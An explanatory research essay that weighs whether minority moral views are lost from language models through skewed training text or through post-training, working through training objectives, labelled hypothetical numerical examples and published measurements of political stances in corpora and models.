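# Are minority moral views lost from language models through skewed training text or through post-training?

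## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When someone asks an open moral question, an assistant usually gives one of a few common positions or surveys them. It seldom adopts a minority moral view, meaning a considered position that only a small share of a stated population holds. Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring children into the world, is a possible example.

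There are two main explanations for why minority moral views are missing from language models' answers. The first is that models learn these views from their training text but stop expressing them during post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The second is that the training text already underrepresents these views compared with how common they are among people. If post-training removed the views, a developer can recover them from the original human writing, but if that writing underrepresents them, going back to it will reproduce the shortfall.

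### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network, which repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The average penalty, called the cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) infer in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that if a question recurs in the text with answers from many internet users, training pushes the model to give each answer about as often as those users did. They offer this as a descriptive analogy, since overfitting and cues in the text that hint at the answer can both distort the frequencies.

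The network at this point is a base model, which continues a document in whatever voice the document suggests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who can write many characters, and they describe later training as refining one of them, the Assistant. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, illustrates the difference by giving the same unfinished sentences to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The base version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and it completed a sentence about abortion access by calling such access a right. The assistant version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides about abortion.

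Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT uses the same penalty as before, but on a curated set of prompts and answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show that in the limiting case where each prompt has a single target answer, the model minimizes the penalty by giving that answer a probability of one. So imitation alone can narrow the range of answers a model gives, even before any training on comparisons between answers.

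Preference optimisation starts from comparisons in which a rater marks one answer as better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that predicts those ratings, then train the language model to get high reward while penalising it for straying from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons. Both methods aim for a model that multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so a slight average preference for one answer can lead the model to give it far more often than the others.

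Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of "midtraining" on more selective data, and 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. The model then goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, the last largely on tasks with checkable answers. The boundary between human text and post-training is less clear than the two explanations suggest, because the developers deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining data. Even the base model has therefore trained on some assistant-style text.

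### Sampling an opinion distribution

A model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. A model's opinion distribution is the share of its answers that takes each position. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, measured it by having models answer survey questions in their own words and using a second language model to sort the replies into the survey's options. Base models got the question as an interview transcript to continue, while post-trained models got an instruction to play a survey participant. An older, quicker method reads off the probabilities of the option letters A, B, C and D, but the order of the options affects the result.

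They call this task emulation and distinguish it from estimation, where the researcher asks the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option. Base models were better at emulation, and post-trained models were generally better at estimation. A model may correctly report that a tenth of Americans hold some view, yet almost never give that view as its answer.

Many studies compare two distributions using total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. TVD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Others use entropy, which measures how evenly one distribution is spread over its options.

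Rare views are hard to measure. If a view makes up 4% of answers, a sample of 100 will miss it about 2% of the time, but at 0.2% the sample will miss it 82% of the time. Measurements also depend on the sampling temperature, T. Sampling raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so temperatures below 1 favour tokens that were already common. At T = 0.6, a view with a 4% chance in a two-way, one-token choice drops to about 0.5%, even without post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 0.6 for both base and post-trained models. Using the same temperature keeps the comparison between stages fair, but it makes every model look narrower than its raw probabilities. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled their post-trained models at 1.5 to encourage variety, but the answers stayed narrow.

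### Why human text stays in the mix

Developers also train models on text that models wrote. Karouzos and colleagues count about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models in the SFT data for Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Rare material can be lost this way. If a model expresses a view in one answer out of 500, and the next model trains on 500 of its answers, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the view. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated training on generated text makes the tails of a distribution progressively disappear.

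A human-data anchor is human-written text that developers keep in the training mix to stop this drift by resupplying the rare material each time. But it ties the model to the distribution of views in the text, and the two explanations differ on whether that matches the distribution of views among people.

### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the suppression explanation is that the base model produces minority views at roughly the share people hold them, SFT doesn't change this, and only preference optimisation removes them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that human raters favour familiar-sounding text, so even a flawless reward model and optimiser would favour typical answers. They also found that a prompt asking for several responses with their probabilities recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. However,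 they tested this on creative writing, and they grant that SFT can also narrow answers. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the loss to the algorithm, whose penalty for moving away from the starting model can in extreme cases leave minority preferences "virtually disregarded".

The weaker and more defensible form of the post-training explanation attributes the loss to post-training as a whole. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think lost most of its diversity at SFT, before any preference optimisation, while the Instruct version, trained on different data, lost less at SFT and more at DPO. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related pattern in the older OLMo 2, where the gap between the distribution requested in the prompt and the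 one the model produced grew at every post-training stage. The base models in that study also sampled unreliably, which makes it harder to treat a base model as an accurate record of its training text.

In its strong form, the corpus explanation is that the training text fixes each moral view's share, the base model copies those shares, and post-training changes little. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, conclude that the match between the data's political stances and the model's is "already established during pretraining". They call this an association. Post-training could also contribute, because by their counts the political documents in the SFT and DPO data lean further left than those in any pretraining corpus they sampled. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) supports the corpus explanation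 by analogy, because models' cognitive biases still grouped by pretraining after researchers swapped the instruction data between models.

A combination of the two explanations seems to fit much of the evidence. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), on models that predict human judgements, describes post-training as adding a systematic shift to whatever bias the base model already had and sharply reducing variance. The paper describes its evidence as soft because the comparison cannot cleanly separate the two sources of bias.

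Another possibility is that much of the loss is an artefact of how views are counted. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism, where a model's repeated answers match a population's proportions, from Overton pluralism, where a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) finds that post-trained models give longer answers that combine what several base-model answers said separately, and finds little evidence that useful information disappears. Counting one position per answer would then overstate the loss. Minority views may benefit less from this shift, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree, and a view that few people hold can fail the second test.

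The forms differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Base model | Post-trained model | Attempts at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only preference optimisation suppresses | View near its share among people | Sharp fall, all of it after SFT | View returns to its share among people |
| Post-training as a whole suppresses | Near or somewhat below that share | Fall at SFT, preference optimisation or both | View returns towards the base model's share |
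| Corpus fixes the shares | View at its share in text | About the same as the base model | No return above the share in text |
| Both contribute | View at its share in text | Further fall | View returns to its share in text and stops |
| Answers gather several views | Views in separate answers | Views side by side in one answer | Little to recover |

The last column is the easiest to misread. A successful recovery is not enough to support suppression, because an instruction to argue for the view should also work under the corpus explanation. A view that fills 4% of a large body of text has given the model plenty of examples. The informative measure is the share the view gets when the prompt does not name it. Even that can mislead if the prompt asks for percentages, because a model may have learned the figure from published polls.

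### Three senses of "lost"

A view can be missing because the model cannot represent it, meaning that nothing in the network distinguishes the view or its arguments from others. This would happen if the view hardly appeared in the corpus or if training erased it. The model may also be able to voice the view but rarely do so by default, when asked a neutral question that names no perspective. Or it may fail to take up the view even when the prompt asks for it, which is a loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly measured default answers, and that a narrow default may be intended and harmless as long as users can override it.

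They also split failures of steering into "can't" and "won't". In a "can't" failure, the model does not identify which answer fits the requested view. In a "won't" failure, it identifies that answer but gives another. When they trained models towards one side of a value disagreement, most steering failures were of the "can't" kind. But a small amount of further training on recognition questions raised both recognition and steering from near zero to over 90%, so these failures were easy to reverse and may not mean that the representation was lost. Tam found similar evidence for party politics. A simple classifier reading the post-trained Llama's internal activations could still tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, although the model's answers were balanced.

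The strong suppression explanation requires only that post-training changed which moral views the model expresses by default. The corpus explanation also predicts that skewed training text mostly affects these defaults, unless a view is so rare in the text that the model never learned it.

### Whose minority, and which views

Whether a moral view is a minority view depends on the population being considered. People who write online are not a random sample of people, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that unequal internet access puts the values of the internet's dominant contributors into the training text. A small group that publishes a great deal may make up a larger share of the text than of the population, while a view common among people who seldom write may be scarce in the text. Sorensen and colleagues account for this in their hypothesis that current alignment techniques can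 reduce pluralism relative to *internet users*. A base model could match internet users perfectly and still under-represent a view relative to the wider population.

The second mismatch is that researchers have mostly measured political views rather than moral ones. Ceron and colleagues counted stances on eight policy issues, and Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 survey questions about economics. Such questions often split a population into large blocs, so a skew between left and right is weak evidence about a position that one person in ten or one in a hundred holds. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the subject. It compares models' judgements of 116 moral vignettes with those of a representative American sample, and finds that most models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to that sample, than on authority, loyalty and sanctity.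 But the weight a model gives to loyalty is different from how often it defends an unpopular moral position. Applying the political results to minority moral views requires a fairly long inference.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose 10% of people hold some moral view. It appears in 4% of the relevant text, 4% of the base model's answers and 0.2% of the post-trained model's answers.

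| Step | Change in share | Percentage points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to text (corpus skew) | 10% to 4% | 6 | 2.5-fold |
| Base to post-trained (post-training narrowing) | 4% to 0.2% | 3.8 | 20-fold |

Skewed training text accounts for about 61% of the loss of minority moral views when the loss is measured in percentage points, but post-training has a far larger effect when the loss is measured as a ratio. Both calculations are correct, so the answer depends partly on the choice of scale.

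TVD measures differences in percentage points. If the question has only two positions, the distance between people and text is 0.06 and the distance between base and post-trained answers is 0.038. Had post-training eliminated the view, the second distance would have risen only to 0.04. A study can therefore report a small distance even when a rare view disappears. The ratio is closer to what someone asking a model the question would notice. The view would appear in about one in 25 base answers and one in 500 post-trained ones.

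The ratio also helps in choosing which loss to repair. In this example, undoing the post-training loss would bring the view's share back to 4%. Raising its share of the text to 10% would bring it only to 0.5% if post-training still cut the share 20-fold.

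## What the training objectives predict

Each stage of training pushes a model towards the lowest penalty or the highest reward. Algebra shows what would happen to a view's share if training reached that point. Real training stops short, so the results indicate which way the share would move more than where it would end up.

### Pretraining copies the shares in the text

Take a question with two positions, and suppose the rarer one makes up 4% of the answers in the training text. If a model gives that position a probability of m, its average penalty is

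−0.04 ln(m) − 0.96 ln(1 − m)

The slope of this expression is zero when 0.04/m = 0.96/(1 − m), which gives m = 0.04. With any number of positions, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text's. This is because cross-entropy is the text's own entropy, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text and the model. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the text's probabilities to the model's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

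This penalty depends on how often a view appears in the text, not on how many people hold it. In the invented example from the previous section, 10% of people hold the view. A model that gave it 10% would have an average penalty of 0.193, while a model that matched the text's 4% would have one of 0.168. So if a base model started with the population's share, pretraining would pull it down to the text's share.

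The penalty applies to tokens, though, and people can word the same moral position in many ways. A model that predicted every token's probability perfectly would also give each position the right share, but no model does. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect roughly the right shares anyway. If a model gave answers with a certain meaning too often, making every wording of that answer less likely would lower its penalty, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. The model can only make this adjustment if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest.

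They tested it by sampling repeated answers to factual and mathematical questions, grouping them by meaning, and checking whether, for example, answers that made up 70% of a model's samples were right about 70% of the time. Base models' answer frequencies matched their accuracy well when they answered in a word or a sentence, but less well when they reasoned step by step first. For instruction-tuned models, the match was unreliable in every format. Moral questions have no answer key, so these results support the mechanism but don't measure any moral view's share. They also suggest that a base model may reflect its training text better when it states a position briefly than when it reasons first.

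### Rare positions are harder to learn

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. The shortage matters most for rare positions. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 independent answers to a question. A position with a true share of 4% will appear about 40 times, give or take 6, so its share in the corpus will typically be off by around 15%. A position with a true share of 0.2% will appear about twice, and has a 14% chance of not appearing at all. These errors go in both directions, so some rare views will be over-represented by chance.

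Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that a calibrated model makes up arbitrary facts at a rate close to the fraction of such facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Unlike a birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, a moral view shares arguments and vocabulary with related views. A model could learn a good deal about antinatalism from text about suffering and consent that never mentions it. The result therefore probably applies better to details, such as which philosopher made which argument, than to the moral view itself.

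Models also have limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% of the mix, but got 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, more training barely helped. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model uses its capacity where it reduces the penalty most, and below some share, learning the web text reduces the penalty more than storing the biographies does.

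There are good reasons to doubt that those thresholds carry over to moral views. The biographies contained hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, and a moral position takes far less space to store. The threshold also falls as models grow, and current assistants are much larger than the models tested. It still seems likely that when capacity is short, a model will lose the details of a rare view before those of a common one.

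### The optimum of reward training

In reward training, the model starts with probabilities p(y) for each answer y and ends with new ones, q(y). Each answer earns a reward r(y). Training tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average of r(y) under q − (1/β) × KL(q, p)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly training changes the model, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Many papers, including that of Xiao and colleagues, use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of β here.

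To find the best q, multiply each starting probability by exp(β × r(y)), and let Z be the sum of the results. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Substituting this back into the objective turns it into

(1/β) × [ln Z − KL(q, q\*)]

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Z doesn't depend on q, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL term, which is zero only when q equals q\*, the unique optimum.

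Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. If the majority answer earns D more reward than the minority one, training multiplies the odds in favour of the majority answer by exp(β × D). In the running example, the minority view starts at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. With β × D = 3, training divides those odds by exp(3), about 20, which leaves them at roughly 1 to 482 and the view's share at 0.2%.

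| β × D | Odds shrink by a factor of | Share starting from 4% | Share starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.56% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.21% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

This assumes that every answer expressing a view earns the same reward. When the reward r varies, training multiplies the view's starting share by the average of exp(β × r) over its answers, and a few high-scoring answers can dominate that average. An unpopular view may therefore survive in whatever phrasing raters like best, perhaps a heavily hedged one. Dierking and colleagues point out that if every majority answer scores at least D higher than every minority answer, the odds shift toward the majority view by a factor of at least exp(β × D).

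### How a slim majority takes over

The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the odds of a rater preferring one answer to another equal exp(D), where D is the difference in reward. A 51–49 split among raters then gives D = ln(51/49), or about 0.04. At the optimum, the model's starting odds are therefore multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power β.

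The table shows what this does to a view that starts at 4%, for different majorities against it.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 55–45 | 3.3% | 0.56% | effectively 0 |
| 60–40 | 2.7% | 0.07% | effectively 0 |

At β = 10, a majority of about 57 to 43 is enough to produce the 20-fold drop in the running example. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual settings make a low-diversity distribution optimal, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably. Their example of a weak penalty corresponds to β = 1,000, where even a 51–49 split shrinks the minority's odds by a factor of more than 10^17.

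Xiao and colleagues also use a 51–49 split, but for training with no penalty, where the model ends up giving only the majority's answer. They use "preference collapse" to mean a different problem, which arises with the penalty and a reward model that captures people's preferences perfectly. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds. Suppose 10% of raters prefer the minority answer, matching the 10% of people who hold the view. The view's odds fall from 1/24 to 1/24 × 1/9 = 1/216, a share of 0.46%. This is far below its share of either the text or the public, because the majority's advantage is applied twice, once through the starting model and once through the raters. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, even the perfect reward model can't bring it back.

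Xiao and colleagues offer evidence that starting models are this lopsided. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the model often gave one response nearly all the probability of the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length explains some of the imbalance, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. A lopsided pair of responses also doesn't imply a lopsided pair of views, because a view's share is the total probability of all the responses that express it.

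Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The optimum is then exp(r(y)) divided by its sum over all answers, which does not depend on the starting model. In the example, the view would return to 10%, which is above its share of the text. A change to post-training could therefore also undo the corpus skew, if raters are representative and choose the answers they agree with.

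But the starting model also prevents gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity (a measure of how improbable its text is, which is low for fluent text) rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard training. They then tried applying the entropy bonus only to responses that were already reasonably likely under the starting model. On Llama-2-7B, this conditional version cut the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 and raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. It seems least promising for rare views, since those are the most likely to fall below the likelihood threshold.

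GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. This suits problems where any good solution will do, such as designing molecules. On a two-sided moral question, it would raise a view from 4% to 50% of answers, far above its share in the population. Objectives with a target mix of views let the developer choose the shares directly.

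### What pooled votes leave out

So far a vote has stood for a moral view, but a vote carries less information than a view does. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when the reward model's input omits something that affects the ratings, such as who the rater is, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others, without accounting for how much each voter cares.

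Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. To use made-up numbers, suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else. Including it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them would prefer answers without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many it has. They don't see this as a clear argument for weighing how strongly people feel, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

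For moral views, this means a small group's strong convictions count for no more than the majority's mild distaste. Raters also judge whole answers, so they may prefer a careful defence of a view they reject to a sloppy defence of one they share, or mark down any answer that takes a side. The reward gap between two moral positions could therefore be much smaller or much larger than the split in people's opinions suggests.

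### Testing the argument

If two views earn equal rewards, the factor exp(β × D) is 1 and their relative shares stay where pretraining left them, even if the penalty is weakened. Under this formula, post-training changes the relative shares only if it rewards one view more than the other. Rewarding a model for solving maths problems gives no direct reason for its moral views to change, but real networks use the same parameters for maths and moral questions, so side effects are possible.

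However, two views are unlikely to earn exactly equal rewards, because raters prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness scores, Zhang and colleagues found that raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the response to which a base model gave a higher probability. They model this preference as an extra reward of α times the log of the starting probability, and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Under this model, training raises the starting odds between two views of equal merit to the power 1 + αβ. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, a 4% view would fall to about 0.7%. That figure is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token probabilities and helpfulness ratings, not from moral positions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more ratings wouldn't fix the problem,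 but also finds that some models give answers that are too varied rather than too narrow.

Familiarity bias also makes the two explanations harder to separate. A view that is scarce in the training text starts with a low probability, which lowers its reward, and post-training then makes it rarer still. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports another way pretraining can affect post-training. Developers usually build reward models from language models, and those built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma, Google's open model family, in the values they favoured. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the preference data. Some of what looks like the raters' preferences may therefore come from pretraining.

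A view with zero probability in the base model stays at zero whatever its reward, because training can only multiply the base model's probabilities. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, and the optimum never reduces a nonzero probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a version of this result as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak here, because a view that appears once in a billion answers satisfies it. A rare view can also stay rare when the reward favours it. If a view starts at 0.01% and training multiplies its odds by 20, it reaches only 0.2%. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in training on checkable answers, where rare lines of reasoning stay rare despite earning reward.

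Reinforcement learning can also only reward answers that the model samples. The model produces a batch of answers to each prompt, and training adjusts their probabilities according to their scores. If a view appears in 4% of answers, a batch of 16 will miss it with probability 0.96^16, or about 52%. If it appears in 0.2%, the chance of missing it is 97%. A 95% chance of seeing the view at least once requires 74 samples in the first case and about 1,500 in the second. A view missed on one prompt can still appear on others, and 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each should produce a 4% view about 640 times. But a rare view has fewer chances to benefit from a reward that favours it, and the common answers become more likely in the meantime.

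### Why the two causes multiply

The literature disagrees about which part of the objective to blame. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, which ties the model to a biased starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the pursuit of average reward and treats the penalty as a partial defence. Taking logs of the optimum shows that both have a point:

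ln(odds after training) = ln(odds before training) − β × D

Xiao and colleagues worry about the starting odds, which include any skew in the text. The other paper covers β × D, the term that post-training adds to the log odds. Since adding to the log odds multiplies the odds themselves, the two effects multiply. In the running example, the view's odds among people are 1/9. Corpus skew multiplies them by 3/8 and reward training by about 1/20, leaving odds of roughly 1/480.

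This separation holds only for reward training with a fixed reward gap, and familiarity bias makes the gap depend on a view's starting share. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works differently because a model at its optimum reproduces each view's share in the example answers. On the prompts SFT covers, a view's share in the original text would then no longer matter.

The sizes of the two effects have to be measured, because everything above is consistent with β × D being either 3 or 0.3. At 3, reward training causes most of the drop in the view's odds in the example. At 0.3, it would cut those odds by only about a quarter, while corpus skew would still cut them by more than 60%.

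## What is in the training text, and how closely base models follow it

Ceron and colleagues have done the most thorough study of training text so far. They measured how closely models follow the text, but they did not compare the text with public opinion.

### Counting political documents

Ceron and colleagues chose three model families whose training texts don't overlap, so that a skew common to all three couldn't come from one shared dataset. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then, in midtraining, on the more selective Dolmino 3. Falcon2 was trained on RefinedWeb and Pythia on the Pile. The researchers left out code and mathematics, drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each corpus, and discarded any that weren't in English. They also sampled Olmo 3's SFT data and processed all of its DPO data. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning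 or neutral.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

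Politically engaged documents make up 5.4% of the pretraining corpora on average and 2.46% of the post-training data. The political text in the post-training data is also more lopsided. Right-leaning documents make up 36% of the political documents in Dolma 3 but only 14% in the SFT data.

On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, the classifier correctly labeled 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and about four in five of its left and right labels were correct. If it makes the same errors on Dolma 3, the true left-to-right ratio there is closer to 2.3 than to 1.77.

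The total amount of political text is less certain, because the classifier mislabelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right, but even a 2% error rate on neutral pages would mean that nearly a third of those labels were wrong.

The researchers also checked which news outlets the political documents came from. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents the researchers could match to an outlet. But their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so left-leaning outlets would have supplied 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents.

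### Comparing stances in text and models

A left or right label doesn't show what a document argues for. Ceron and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether documents support or oppose eight policies, such as expanded environmental protection, restrictive migration policy, and a "liberal society" of civil rights and minority protections. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance is

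(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1, when every document opposes the policy, to 1, when every document supports it. On 200 hand-labelled documents, the classifier's labels were right 78% of the time on average, and it found 84% of the cases it should have. Some of the policies are hard for people to judge too. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.89 between the two human annotators on environmental protection but 0.48 on restrictive financial policy.

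To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They reworded each statement, put it into 12 prompt formats and sampled 30 answers to each version, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

Across the eight policies, the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated with those in Dolma 3 at 0.92 and with those in Dolmino 3 at 0.91. After SFT, the model's stances correlated with those in the SFT data at 0.96, and after DPO they correlated with those in the DPO data at 0.93. Falcon2's stances correlated with those in RefinedWeb at 0.88. The correlation between Pythia and the Pile was 0.66, which is not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers.

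These results are decent evidence against post-training creating a political lean from nothing. The Olmo 3 base model already leans the same way as its training text on most of the eight issues, though on two its stance was too weak to distinguish from zero. A correlation alone is not enough to support the researchers' broader conclusion that the match between data and model is in place by the end of pretraining.

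### Why a high correlation can hide narrowing

The researchers used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, regardless of its slope. If post-training doubled a model's stance on every issue, a stance of 0.45 on a policy would become 0.9, and the minority side's share of answers would drop from 27.5% to 5%, even though the correlation with the text wouldn't change.

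A model could lose every minority position on these eight issues and still correlate highly with its training text. If a model always gave whichever answer is more common in the pretraining text, all its stances would be 1 or −1. Based on the paper's document counts, those stances would correlate with the text's at 0.93, slightly higher than the real Olmo 3 base model's correlation with Dolma 3. The counts appear to come from the training data of the previous generation, Olmo 2, whose results the researchers describe as very similar.

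The counts also show how much smaller the minority side can be in one dataset than in another with similar stances. The stances in the pretraining text and the SFT data correlate at 0.93, yet the shares look like this:

| Minority position in the pretraining text | Pretraining text | SFT data | DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a liberal society | 21% | 3% | 7% |
| Against expanded environmental protection | 20% | 3% | 5% |
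| Against an expanded welfare state | 23% | 8% | 11% |
| Against open foreign policy | 38% | 14% | 20% |
| For restrictive migration policy | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| For law and order | 42% | 31% | 39% |
| For liberal economic policy | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| For restrictive financial policy | 22% | 23% | 11% |

Among documents that take a side, the share opposing a liberal society is about one-seventh as large in the SFT data as in the pretraining text. Some of the SFT figures come from small counts (only 43 documents opposed a liberal society), and classifier errors matter more when a position is rare. But the drop is large on several issues, and Ceron and colleagues found significantly stronger stances in Olmo 3's SFT data than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, so post-training could plausibly narrow a model's views in this way,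 and experiments that follow a model through training suggest that SFT sets its stances.

Eight issues are also too few to compare training stages. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with Dolma 3 is 0.62 to 0.99 for the base model and 0.80 to 0.99 after SFT. The apparent rise from 0.91 to 0.96 could easily be noise, as could a much larger change in either direction.

It is also hard to show that Olmo 3 learned its stances from Dolma 3 in particular, because the stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model that matches one corpus will probably match the others.

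Comparing shares directly would be more informative. For example, if 21% of the relevant documents oppose a policy, we could check whether the base model opposes it in about 21% of its answers. The stance scores could in principle show this, but base models often fail to follow the instructions in a survey prompt, and random answers pull a stance towards zero. A base model that appears balanced may therefore be answering at random. If post-training then makes the model better at answering, its stances will strengthen even if its underlying distribution of views hasn't narrowed.

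A left-to-right ratio is also a poor measure of how well a corpus covers rare moral positions, because many don't belong to either side. Antinatalists, for example, could disagree about taxes and migration. A corpus could have a left-to-right ratio of 1 and contain almost nothing in defence of antinatalism.

### Comparing the text with public opinion

A ratio of 1.77 shows an imbalance, but it is corpus skew only if opinion in the population is split differently. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares corpora with public opinion on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and voting rights. An existing survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. The researchers searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case and had Llama 3 70B score every document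 from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). They converted the average score into a probability of support.

The five corpora had similar leanings, which differed from those of the survey respondents. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring corpus skew. The models' answers generally matched the text more closely than they matched the public's views. Two early Olmo models correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the variation between cases, so much of how the models answered has some other explanation.

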